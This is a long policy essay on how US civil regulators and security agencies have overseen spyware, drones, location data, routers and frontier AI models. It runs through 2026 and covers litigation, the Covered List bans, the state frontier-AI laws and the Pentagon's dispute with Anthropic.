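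In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable for breaking federal and Californian anti-hacking laws and for breach of contract, and penalised it for refusing to hand over evidence. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $444,000 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, SecurityWeek (2025) reported. Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the compensation. She reasoned that courts had seen too few cases of smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*.

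The injunction Hamilton issued at the same time was a bigger threat to NSO, which had said that such an order could put it out of business. The injunction bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts, using technology that interacts with the service, or maintaining its customers' access to systems that depend on it. It does not cover other messaging services or directly bind NSO's government customers. It took effect on 28 January 2026, after Hamilton refused to suspend it during NSO's appeal.

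In June, Meta returned to court and alleged that NSO had opened at least 23 accounts, set up test groups in at least 13 countries, and provided the systems behind two rounds of malicious links (The Wire, 2026). In October, Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp had withheld details of how it detected the accounts so that spyware companies could not learn to avoid detection, and she found the remaining evidence insufficient. Apple dropped its own lawsuit in 2024 out of a similar fear (Smalley, 2026), which suggests that secrecy can weaken private cases as well as government ones.

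Victims with fewer resources have had less success in court. Journalists and other staff at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in 2022 over at least 226 Pegasus infections of their and their colleagues' phones. A federal court dismissed the case in September 2026, and the plaintiffs plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

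WhatsApp's suit nevertheless produced a public finding of liability, sworn testimony about how NSO operates, and an injunction, none of which the government's measures had produced. NSO can lobby an administration to take it off the Entity List, but it has to persuade judges to lift the injunction.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, an international effort covering spyware and other hacking tools and services, at a conference in London in February 2024. Governments, technology companies and campaign groups take part. Its founders did not propose a ban, because many participating governments buy these products and regard some uses as legitimate.

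In April 2025 more than 20 states endorsed a code of practice on commercial spyware. They pledged to use spyware lawfully and only where necessary, supervise their own agencies, consider a seller's conduct before buying, apply export controls, and support victims. The United States joined shortly afterwards, but Israel, the most important exporter, did not.

The code is voluntary and has no inspectors or penalties. Greece and Hungary endorsed it despite their own spyware scandals, so endorsement is weak evidence of good behaviour. The code's most practical part may be the commitment on purchasing, since governments are almost the only customers for mercenary spyware. If enough governments refused to buy from sellers with a record of abuse, those sellers would lose much of their income, even without a new treaty.

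### When the regulator is also a customer

Critics object that a government that wants to use spyware will not restrain it. American agencies did want to use it. The FBI tested Pegasus in late 2020 and early 2021, and *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that the Drug Enforcement Administration was using Graphite. Israel's defence ministry licenses spyware exports and also has an interest in the diplomatic ties they bring. The conflict of interest was particularly direct when Hacking Team appealed to its Italian customers.

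Yet the FBI's testing of NSO's spyware did not stop BIS from adding the company to the Entity List a few months later, or President Biden from restricting government purchases of commercial spyware. Agencies that buy spyware also have leverage that the FTC lacks, because spyware companies want the American government as a customer and may drop abusive clients to win its business. Security agencies also have good reason to worry about a tool that can infect their own diplomats' phones. These motives protect officials better than journalists, and they weaken once Americans own the company.

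On 1 December 2026 Polish prosecutors said they had charged nine people over the previous government's use of Pegasus. The next day Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who says he was among its targets, alleged that NSO "had full access" to what the Polish services collected. NSO has long denied having such access and did not respond to this claim, according to *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026). Amnesty International analysed NSO documents and found that the company runs the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitors customers' systems, which supports part of Tusk's allegation. If Tusk is right, the agencies that bought Pegasus also gave a foreign company information about Polish politics. Poland investigated its own services only after voters had replaced the government that used the spyware.

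The clearest comparison comes from December 2025, when the FTC upheld the SpyFone ban and the Treasury lifted sanctions on the three people linked to Intellexa. Both agencies answered to the same president. The FTC, which does not need stalkerware for its own work, took public comments and published a reasoned decision. The Treasury acted without a public hearing. The two decisions suggest that a restriction is easier to undo quietly when officials need not explain the change to the public. They cannot prove that buying a product corrupts how a government regulates it, especially since the Treasury was not itself a spyware customer.

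## Drones, personal data, cars and routers, 2012 to 2026

Spyware alarmed officials because of what it could do to a phone, but with drones, location data, cars and home routers, they came to worry more about who made the product or who bought the data. Civil regulators were the first to oversee all four and mostly still do. Since 2017, security agencies have added bans based on a company's nationality or the location of its factory.

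### Safety rules and the power to disable drones

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to open American airspace to civilian drones. The agency's main rule, issued in 2016, lets certified pilots fly drones under 55 pounds for business, normally below 400 feet and within sight. EPIC, the privacy group that had opposed NSA control of civilian computers, petitioned the FAA in 2012 for rules on surveillance by drone. The FAA refused because it did not consider privacy an immediate safety concern, and EPIC's lawsuits failed on procedural grounds.

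The FAA's Remote ID rule, which the agency has enforced since March 2024, requires most drones to broadcast an identification number, their position, altitude and speed, and the pilot's location. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only officials can match the number to a registered owner. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit rejected a drone retailer's argument that the rule amounted to warrantless surveillance.

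Remote ID helps police find careless drone pilots, but hostile pilots can fly without it. In 2018 Congress let the Justice and Homeland Security departments track, jam, seize or destroy drones that credibly threatened certain sites and events. Doing so might otherwise have broken laws against wiretapping, hacking and sabotaging aircraft. Congress repeatedly extended this power past its original expiry date in 2022, and in December 2025 gave counter-drone powers to state and local police too. The FAA still managed the airspace, and counter-drone work conflicted with that role in February 2026, when the agency briefly closed the skies over El Paso, Texas. Border officers had reportedly fired a Pentagon anti-drone laser nearby before the FAA had finished assessing the danger to aircraft.

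### The measures against DJI

DJI, based in Shenzhen, makes most of the world's consumer drones. American restrictions on it accumulated over eight years, and the stated reason kept changing.

| Date | Who acted | Measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Army | Units must stop using DJI products | Cyber vulnerabilities |
| December 2019 | Congress | The Pentagon may not buy or fly Chinese drones | Country of manufacture |
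| December 2020 | BIS | Entity List | Aiding surveillance inside China |
| October 2022 | Pentagon | List of Chinese military companies | Ties to China's defence industry |
| December 2023 | Congress | Ban extended to all federal agencies, and later to federal grant money | Country of manufacture |
| December 2024 | Congress | A one-year security review | A risk still to be assessed |
| December 2025 | FCC | Covered List, along with all other foreign-made drones | Spying, sabotage and dependence on foreign factories |

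BIS listed DJI, accusing it of enabling human-rights abuses in China, but American shops could still sell the company's drones. The Pentagon's list bars DJI from contracts with the defence and homeland security departments. From 2027 the Pentagon will also be unable to buy listed companies' products through third parties, according to *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026).

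DJI sued over the Pentagon's list in October 2024. A district judge upheld the listing in September 2025. He thought the evidence imperfect but deferred to the Pentagon on national security (PetaPixel, *DJI Loses Its Lawsuit Against the Pentagon*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit partly reversed his ruling in August 2026, a week after another judge blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the Chinese company WuXi AppTec (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

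DJI's appeal depended on two Pentagon findings, that the company received help through Chinese military planning bodies and that it contributed to China's defence industry. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the appeals court accepted the first. The published evidence was a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. DJI said it had never received anything through that status, but the judges found the Pentagon's inference reasonable. The Pentagon had redacted its entire explanation for the second finding. The district judge had not looked at the secret version, so the appeals court sent the case back.

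DJI also argued that the Pentagon should have given it advance notice. Under the legal theory it chose, DJI had to show that the listing had largely shut it out of its business. The court noted that DJI still described itself as the market leader. Meanwhile, in June 2026, the Pentagon listed DJI again for new reasons, including an affiliation with China's paramilitary police. The Pentagon did not publicly accuse DJI of spying on American customers.

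### All foreign-made drones

The 2025 defence act, passed in December 2024, gave security agencies a year to decide whether DJI and Autel, a Chinese rival, posed an unacceptable risk. If none of them decided, the FCC had to put both companies on its Covered List. The FCC was involved because drones contain radios, and most radio equipment needs its authorisation before anyone can import or sell it. Equipment on the Covered List cannot be authorised.

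DJI asked five agencies to examine its products, but none began a review, according to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026). On 21 December 2025, two days before the deadline, an interagency group convened by the White House sent the FCC a much broader finding that covered every drone and critical drone component made abroad. The FCC listed them all the next day, and its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) explains that the law gave it no discretion. The FCC thus still authorises radios, but must refuse those that security agencies name.

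The group's two reasons were that foreign-made drones "could enable persistent surveillance, data exfiltration, and destructive operations", and that the United States needed a drone industry that could meet wartime demand. Only the second reason comfortably covers drones from allies such as Norway. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the finding did not name DJI or Autel, although it cited the section of the defence act that does.

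DJI challenged the decision in the Ninth Circuit in February 2026, arguing in its *Petition for Review* (2026) that the FCC exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. The FCC asked the court to dismiss the case because one of its bureaus had made the decision, and companies must normally appeal to the full Commission before going to court. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* that the Commission has no deadline for ruling on such appeals. A ban can therefore take effect at once while the company waits for the ruling it needs before it can sue.

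### Whether any agency published evidence of spying

No American agency appears to have published evidence that DJI passed its customers' data to the Chinese government. The closest is a leaked bulletin from August 2017, in which immigration investigators in Los Angeles, citing an unnamed source, said with "moderate confidence" that DJI was supplying China with data on American infrastructure and police. DJI called the claims false. In 2021, a leaked summary of a Pentagon test said testers had found no malicious code in two DJI models made for governments. The Pentagon said the release was unauthorised and that it still considered DJI a potential threat.

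In 2020 the French security company Synacktiv found that DJI's Android app could install software without going through Google's app store, which would let DJI, or anyone who controlled DJI, change what the app did on a customer's phone. This finding is evidence of a capability, and the FCC's notice also describes what foreign drones "could" do. Karl Bode, a critic of the policy, wrote in July 2026 that the administration had offered no hard evidence and was protecting less popular American companies from competition (Bode, in *drone ban*).

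Officials have a reasonable case for acting before they have proof. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and a malicious update might leave no trace until someone used it. Some of the evidence may be classified. But almost any device that receives updates could receive a malicious one, so the argument justifies tests and limits on updates at least as well as a ban. The agencies could have run such tests on DJI's products during the review that Congress ordered, but if DroneXL is right, they did not.

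### Exemptions, prices and supply

The Pentagon began to narrow the ban within about two weeks. On 7 January 2026 it exempted drones on its "Blue UAS" list, which have passed security tests, and drones that met the "Buy American" standard. That standard requires that a drone be made in the United States and that American components account for more than 65% of its component costs. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026) shows that the Pentagon based only the first exemption on security tests and justified the second by the need for a domestic industry. Neither exemption was open to DJI or Autel. Toy drones became exempt in June.

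Other companies can apply for a "conditional approval" from the Pentagon or Homeland Security. By 21 July, 15 companies had one for drones or drone parts, including firms from Norway, Austria, Switzerland and Hungary. The FCC (2026) announced that day that these approvals would last as long as each company kept to its plan for moving production to the United States. Such plans address the fear of wartime shortages but do not make today's drones harder to hack, so the approvals look more like industrial policy than a check on spying.

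The December decision stopped new models but left existing ones on sale. In July the FCC proposed to end imports of many of those too. One proposal covers equipment from nine companies but would let owners keep flying what they have, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). Another would cover foreign drones that the FCC (2026) defines as "military-grade", including those that weigh at least 55 pounds, spray pesticides, carry thermal cameras or laser scanners, or fly in formation for light shows. Popa (2026) reported in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* that this proposal would cover DJI models the FCC had already approved. An earlier, similar proposal on older Chinese telecoms and camera equipment became an order in three months.

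Many people defended their Chinese-made drones when the US government asked for public comments, according to *Is the US banning drones from China* (Razdan, 2026). Fire departments use drones with thermal cameras to find missing people and hot spots, and farmers use drones to spray crops. The proposal exempts imports for the federal government, but not for the local police and fire services that do most rescue work.

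Replacements have been expensive. The Interior Department grounded most of its fleet in 2020, and according to an internal memo reported by the *Financial Times*, Pentagon-approved drones cost eight to 14 times as much as its earlier purchases. Only five approved models existed then, so the gap has probably narrowed. DJI's supply to the United States had already shrunk before the FCC acted. Customs officers began holding shipments in late 2024 over suspected forced labour, which DJI denied, and the company did not release its 2025 flagship in the country. The FCC's action is therefore only partly responsible for the shortages that followed.

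### Location data

Many phone apps record their users' locations and send the coordinates to companies called data brokers, along with an advertising number that identifies the phone. A broker may not know the owner's name, but the phone's location at night usually reveals it.

The FTC treated this trade as a harm to consumers. In 2022 it sued the broker Kochava for selling data that could trace people to abortion clinics, places of worship and domestic-violence shelters. In January 2024 it banned another broker, X-Mode, from selling sensitive location data, on the grounds that consumers had not meaningfully agreed to this and could suffer discrimination or violence. That December it took similar action against Gravy Analytics, whose subsidiary Venntel sold data to federal agencies. The Gravy order exempts some national security and law enforcement uses, so it restricts government purchases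 less than private ones.

Congress failed to pass a general privacy law but quickly agreed on a narrower one. The House voted 414 to 0 for the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which took effect in June 2024. It forbids brokers to supply Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A company counts as controlled if people or firms based in one of those countries own at least 20% of it. The FTC enforces the act, so a consumer protection agency now has to investigate foreign ownership. The act has a large gap, because a company that sells data it collected directly from its own users does not count as a broker.

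The Justice Department's rule, in force since April 2025, goes further. It bans some sales and allows other dealings, such as hiring a Chinese cloud provider, only under security conditions. The department's National Security Division, which prosecutes spies, administers the rule.

| | FTC orders | 2024 act | Justice Department rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer** | FTC | FTC | Justice Department |
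| **Sellers covered** | One named company at a time | Data brokers | Almost any American person or company |
| **Forbidden buyers** | Any, for sensitive places | Four countries and companies they control | The same four plus Cuba and Venezuela, and people and companies linked to them |
| **Minimum amount** | None | None | For example, locations of more than 1,000 devices or health data on more than 10,000 people within a year |
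| **Does consent matter?** | Yes | Only if the person asked for the transfer | No |

The Justice Department's rule sets no minimum amount for location data from listed government sites or for data marketed as being about government staff. These exceptions show that the rule mainly protects government staff. Neither the act nor the rule stops a broker from selling a clinic's visitor records to an American buyer, though the FTC could still bring a case. Under the rule, a broker that sells bulk data to foreign buyers outside the six countries must require them not to pass it on to those countries. The FTC had no general power to demand this.

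Consumer protection weakened while the security rules grew. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders and credit bureaus, proposed to regulate many data brokers like credit bureaus, citing threats from spies as well as scammers and stalkers. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025, five weeks after the Justice Department's rule took effect.

### Executive Order 13873, Kaspersky and connected cars

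In May 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which lets the Commerce Department block transactions in communications technology and services linked to a "foreign adversary". Officials must find that a transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, but they don't have to show that the product has a flaw or that anyone has misused it. A unit of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security now runs the programme.

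Commerce first used the order to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it banned those of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Antivirus programs can read almost every file on a computer and take frequent updates from their maker, so a government that controlled the maker could steal files or withhold protection. Newspapers had reported in 2017 that Russian hackers used Kaspersky's software to find secret NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky said its software had picked up the files while looking for malware and that the company had deleted them. Commerce based the ban mainly on Russia's power over the company, and gave customers until late September to find an alternative.

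The ban removed the risk of Russian updates but created a smaller problem when Kaspersky passed its American customers to a company called Pango. In September, many found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed Pango's program, UltraAV, and some said they had received no clear warning. BIS had set a deadline for Kaspersky to leave but had no duty to make sure customers could choose the replacement.

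For cars, Commerce regulated a whole class of products. Its January 2025 rule bans certain connectivity and self-driving software with Chinese or Russian links from model year 2027, and connectivity hardware from model year 2030. Carmakers controlled from either country cannot sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there. Officials feared that a foreign government could record through a car's cameras and microphones or disable many cars at once. The road-safety regulator can order a recall for defective brakes or software, but software that works properly is not defective merely because the carmaker is under Chinese government control.

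The rule gives manufacturers several years to change suppliers. It also names the parts that create the risk, so it is more precise than the FCC's drone ban, which covers even foreign batteries and motors. Chinese carmakers sold very few cars in America when Commerce wrote the rule, so it burdened buyers less than a ban on the country's most popular drones.

### Home routers

Commerce also investigated TP-Link, a router brand founded in China, with its American headquarters now in California. In October 2025 newspapers reported that the department had proposed a ban on new sales. By February 2026 it had reportedly shelved the ban before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. If so, officials were willing to give up a security measure, at least temporarily, for better relations with China.

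The FCC then achieved much the same result by a different route when, on 23 March 2026, after another interagency finding, it put all foreign-made consumer routers on the Covered List. Badgi (2026) points out in *The FCC Covered List* that the list, which until recently had named particular suppliers, now covered whole categories. The FCC added power inverters and mobile robots in July. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that a device designed in America but assembled abroad generally counts as foreign, and that the bans are widely understood to target China although they name no country.

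Officials cited the Chinese hacking campaigns known as Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon. Routers played a part in these campaigns, but where a router was made was a poor guide to whether hackers had used it. The Justice Department said in 2024 that Volt Typhoon had mostly hijacked old Cisco and Netgear routers, American brands whose makers no longer issued security updates for them. Microsoft reported the same year that Chinese hackers were stealing passwords through a network made up mostly of TP-Link routers. This shows that the routers were easy to break into, but it doesn't show that TP-Link helped the hackers.

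The ban leaves these old routers in homes, and it could have made the problem worse. FCC rules would have blocked some software changes to listed equipment, so the agency had to issue a waiver to let companies keep updating the routers people already owned. Requiring companies to provide updates for a fixed number of years, whatever the brand, would have addressed the Volt Typhoon weakness more directly.

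No consumer router is entirely American-made (Hively, 2026, *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*), so most brands need a conditional approval to launch new models. Netgear received the first, and by 21 July fourteen companies had one, including Nokia and Amazon's eero. TP-Link did not. *Trump Admin Still Won't Let TP-Link Sell Routers In US* (Slashdot, 2026) relayed that the company still could not sell its latest routers in the United States in late November. Its older models remained legal to sell.

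### What each overseer can see

The FTC can examine an American company as easily as a Chinese one, but it can't easily judge whether a foreign intelligence service might take over a product that has so far worked as advertised. Security agencies can investigate ownership and draw on secret intelligence. Their power to act early matters most when the harm could be thousands of cars stopping at once.

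National security agencies have no reason to look at harm that involves no foreign power. In January 2025, the month the Commerce Department issued its car rule, the FTC accused General Motors of recording drivers' locations as often as every three seconds and selling data about their driving. Insurers had used such data to raise prices or deny coverage. Commerce's rule would not have stopped this, because General Motors and the buyers were American. The FTC's settlement barred the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

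Asus, a Taiwanese company, has faced both consumer protection and national security scrutiny over its routers. In 2016 the FTC found that Asus had advertised security its routers lacked, and that hackers had got into more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. The FTC's order, which runs to 2036, required Asus to tell customers about security updates, set up a security programme and accept outside audits for 20 years. In September 2026 the FCC gave Asus conditional approval to keep introducing foreign-made routers until March 2028. Companies that seek this approval must disclose their supply chains and full ownership (Oberoi, 2026, *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*).

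## Frontier AI, 2023 to May 2026

In early 2023, a company could train and release a frontier AI model without telling any government agency, whereas a router maker needs the FCC's authorisation to sell a new product. Since then, civil regulators have mostly dealt with AI companies' promises to their customers, while federal work on the models' capabilities has relied on security powers or the companies' consent.

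### Consumer protection and state law

The FTC began with familiar kinds of deception. In September 2024 it announced "Operation AI Comply", a set of actions against five companies. According to the law firm Reed Smith, FTC staff saw three of the five cases as deceptive business opportunities, an old type of fraud. A fourth company, DoNotPay, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a lawyer's. It paid $193,000 to settle.

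The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing assistant that could draft customer reviews, and some subscribers had used it to generate hundreds or thousands. In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews. A year later, under a new majority, the FTC withdrew the ban. Inside Privacy, a law blog, called this the agency's first step to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told it to reconsider past orders that burdened AI innovation.

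The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts that a company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive if it supplies the deceptive marketing itself, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr alleged none of these, nor that anyone had published a false review. In the same month, they refused to lift the ban on SpyFone, whose apps were made for secret monitoring.

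Under this reasoning, the FTC could do little about the misuse of frontier models, because a general-purpose model has many lawful uses and its developer seldom knows what a particular customer intends. The FTC said it would keep pursuing companies that lie about what their AI can do, but that is a separate problem from misuse.

The FTC has also looked at companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner. In September 2025, after parents had sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested these products for harm to children and how they made money from them. The FTC can demand such information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

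States have gone further with frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

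New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

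None of this work has moved to security agencies. The FTC still handles deceptive claims and chatbots, and state officials enforce the three frontier laws. Those laws cover some of the dangers that federal security agencies work on, such as AI help with biological weapons and large cyber attacks, but none requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. The main federal threat to them has been a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, with the stated aim of sparing companies a patchwork of state rules.

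### Reports on training and a licence for weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compulsory federal oversight of frontier models. Biden based this oversight on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. A company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describe how it would protect the model from theft, and share the results of its safety tests.

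The threshold was five times the number of operations used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which took about 2 × 10^25. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why governments count operations. They would rather regulate a model by what it can do, but people often discover its abilities only after training or even release, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. Developers know roughly how much computing they will use before they start, and only a handful can afford enough to reach the threshold. Belfield also thought that fear of cyber and biological weapons had driven the new rules from the start.

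Testing remained voluntary. Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In October, a national security memorandum from Biden made the institute the government's main contact for such tests. The memorandum assigned classified testing for cyber threats to the NSA and testing for nuclear risks to the Energy Department. None of the three agencies could stop a release.

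The first attempt at licensing came in the administration's last week, in a January 2025 BIS rule best known for limiting exports of AI chips. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted many transfers by companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. It also exempted open-weight models, which anyone could already download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The 2020 rule on satellite images had similarly eased restrictions on pictures that foreigners already sold. Foreign customers could still use a closed model over the internet without a licence, because the weights stayed on the company's servers.

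Neither control lasted. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, which ended the reports. In May, two days before companies had to comply with the weights rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, calling it burdensome and bad for relations with other countries. Export controls on chips continued, but no federal rule now required a company to report a training run or get a licence for a model.

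### The institutes change their names

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It kept working on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and models that might escape human control, and gained a joint team with the interior ministry to work on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

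The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He then gave the centre a remit of mostly national security work, including testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and searching for hidden flaws in foreign models. The old institute had also aimed to protect public safety and individual rights, but those goals largely disappeared from the new remit. NIST had already removed references to fairness and "responsible AI" from its instructions to the institute's outside researchers.

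The technical work survived better than the broader aims. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

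The Pentagon was brought into AI policy by a dispute that began over a contract with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had supplied defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

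On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal determination, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. A 2018 law covers similar acts by any person. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so the determination led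 to two lawsuits.

In the first case, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which an official warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it, or see what users type. The same official also emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 4 March to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment.

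On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, by two votes to one. The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic, explains that the majority read these words as requiring no bad motive. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk because of limits it openly puts in a contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

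Lin's ruling still stands, so the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from purchases under the 2018 law but cannot enforce Hegseth's wider ban on contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

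The designation restricted what the government and its contractors could buy. It did not give the Pentagon authority over frontier AI in general, and the public could still use Claude. But it put heavy pressure on Anthropic to drop its own safety limits. Earlier security bans, such as those on Kaspersky and DJI, were based on foreign ties. Anthropic had none, and the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

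### Mythos Preview and the contest to lead

On 7 April, less than six weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company reported that the model had autonomously found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work instead of releasing it to the public. Software makers can use such findings to repair their products, but an attacker with the same model could use them to break in.

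Officials had other reasons to expect rapid progress. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that the best public models completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best models of 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, though no public model had yet completed the attack.

The government wanted Anthropic's help because of Mythos. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April. Around the same time, news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos. Lin cited these dealings as evidence that officials did not really think Anthropic was a saboteur.

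CAISI was the obvious agency to assess such a model, but it lost its new head the same month. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). According to the trade site MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* reported that Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and NIST's director became acting head.

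CAISI kept working despite this. On 5 May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the agreements let government testers examine models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. When it announced the agreements, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Later in May, Commerce removed the description of the agreements from its website without explanation.

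Commerce and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed over who should lead the government's work on these models. Commerce had CAISI's testers and BIS's power to require export licences. The Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy across agencies from the White House but has no licensing power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of BIS among the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. It does not list Fall, who held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Executive Order 14409 later gave the job of classifying models to the NSA director rather than to Commerce or Cairncross.

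### Takeover or survival

These changes can be seen as security officials taking over a safety agenda that began with wider aims. The institutes dropped their work on bias, some American tests moved into classified settings, and in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. But federal testing may not have survived without a security justification. The Trump administration cancelled Biden's order and withdrew the Rytr ban, citing innovation, but kept the testing body under a new name.

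The survival account fits 2025 better, because security agencies gained no new authority over models that year and BIS lost both the reports and the weights rule. If Belfield is right that security concerns drove the 2023 regime, security agencies also had less of a purely civilian agenda to take over than the first account implies.

The takeover account is stronger for the spring of 2026, but "security officials" oversimplifies who was involved. The White House removed Burns, apparently because of his former employer. The Pentagon was trying to remove two safety restrictions and showed no interest in running its own safety programme.

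Britain's experience suggests that a security label need not weaken testing. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI has about $15 million this year. When OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety tests of their mid-2026 models, they credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. No developer or federal agency is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

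In late June the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's existing role into law and let its budget rise to $20 million. The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some members have discussed placing it in the Energy, State or Defense department, partly because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with testing for safety.

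## Frontier AI, June to December 2026

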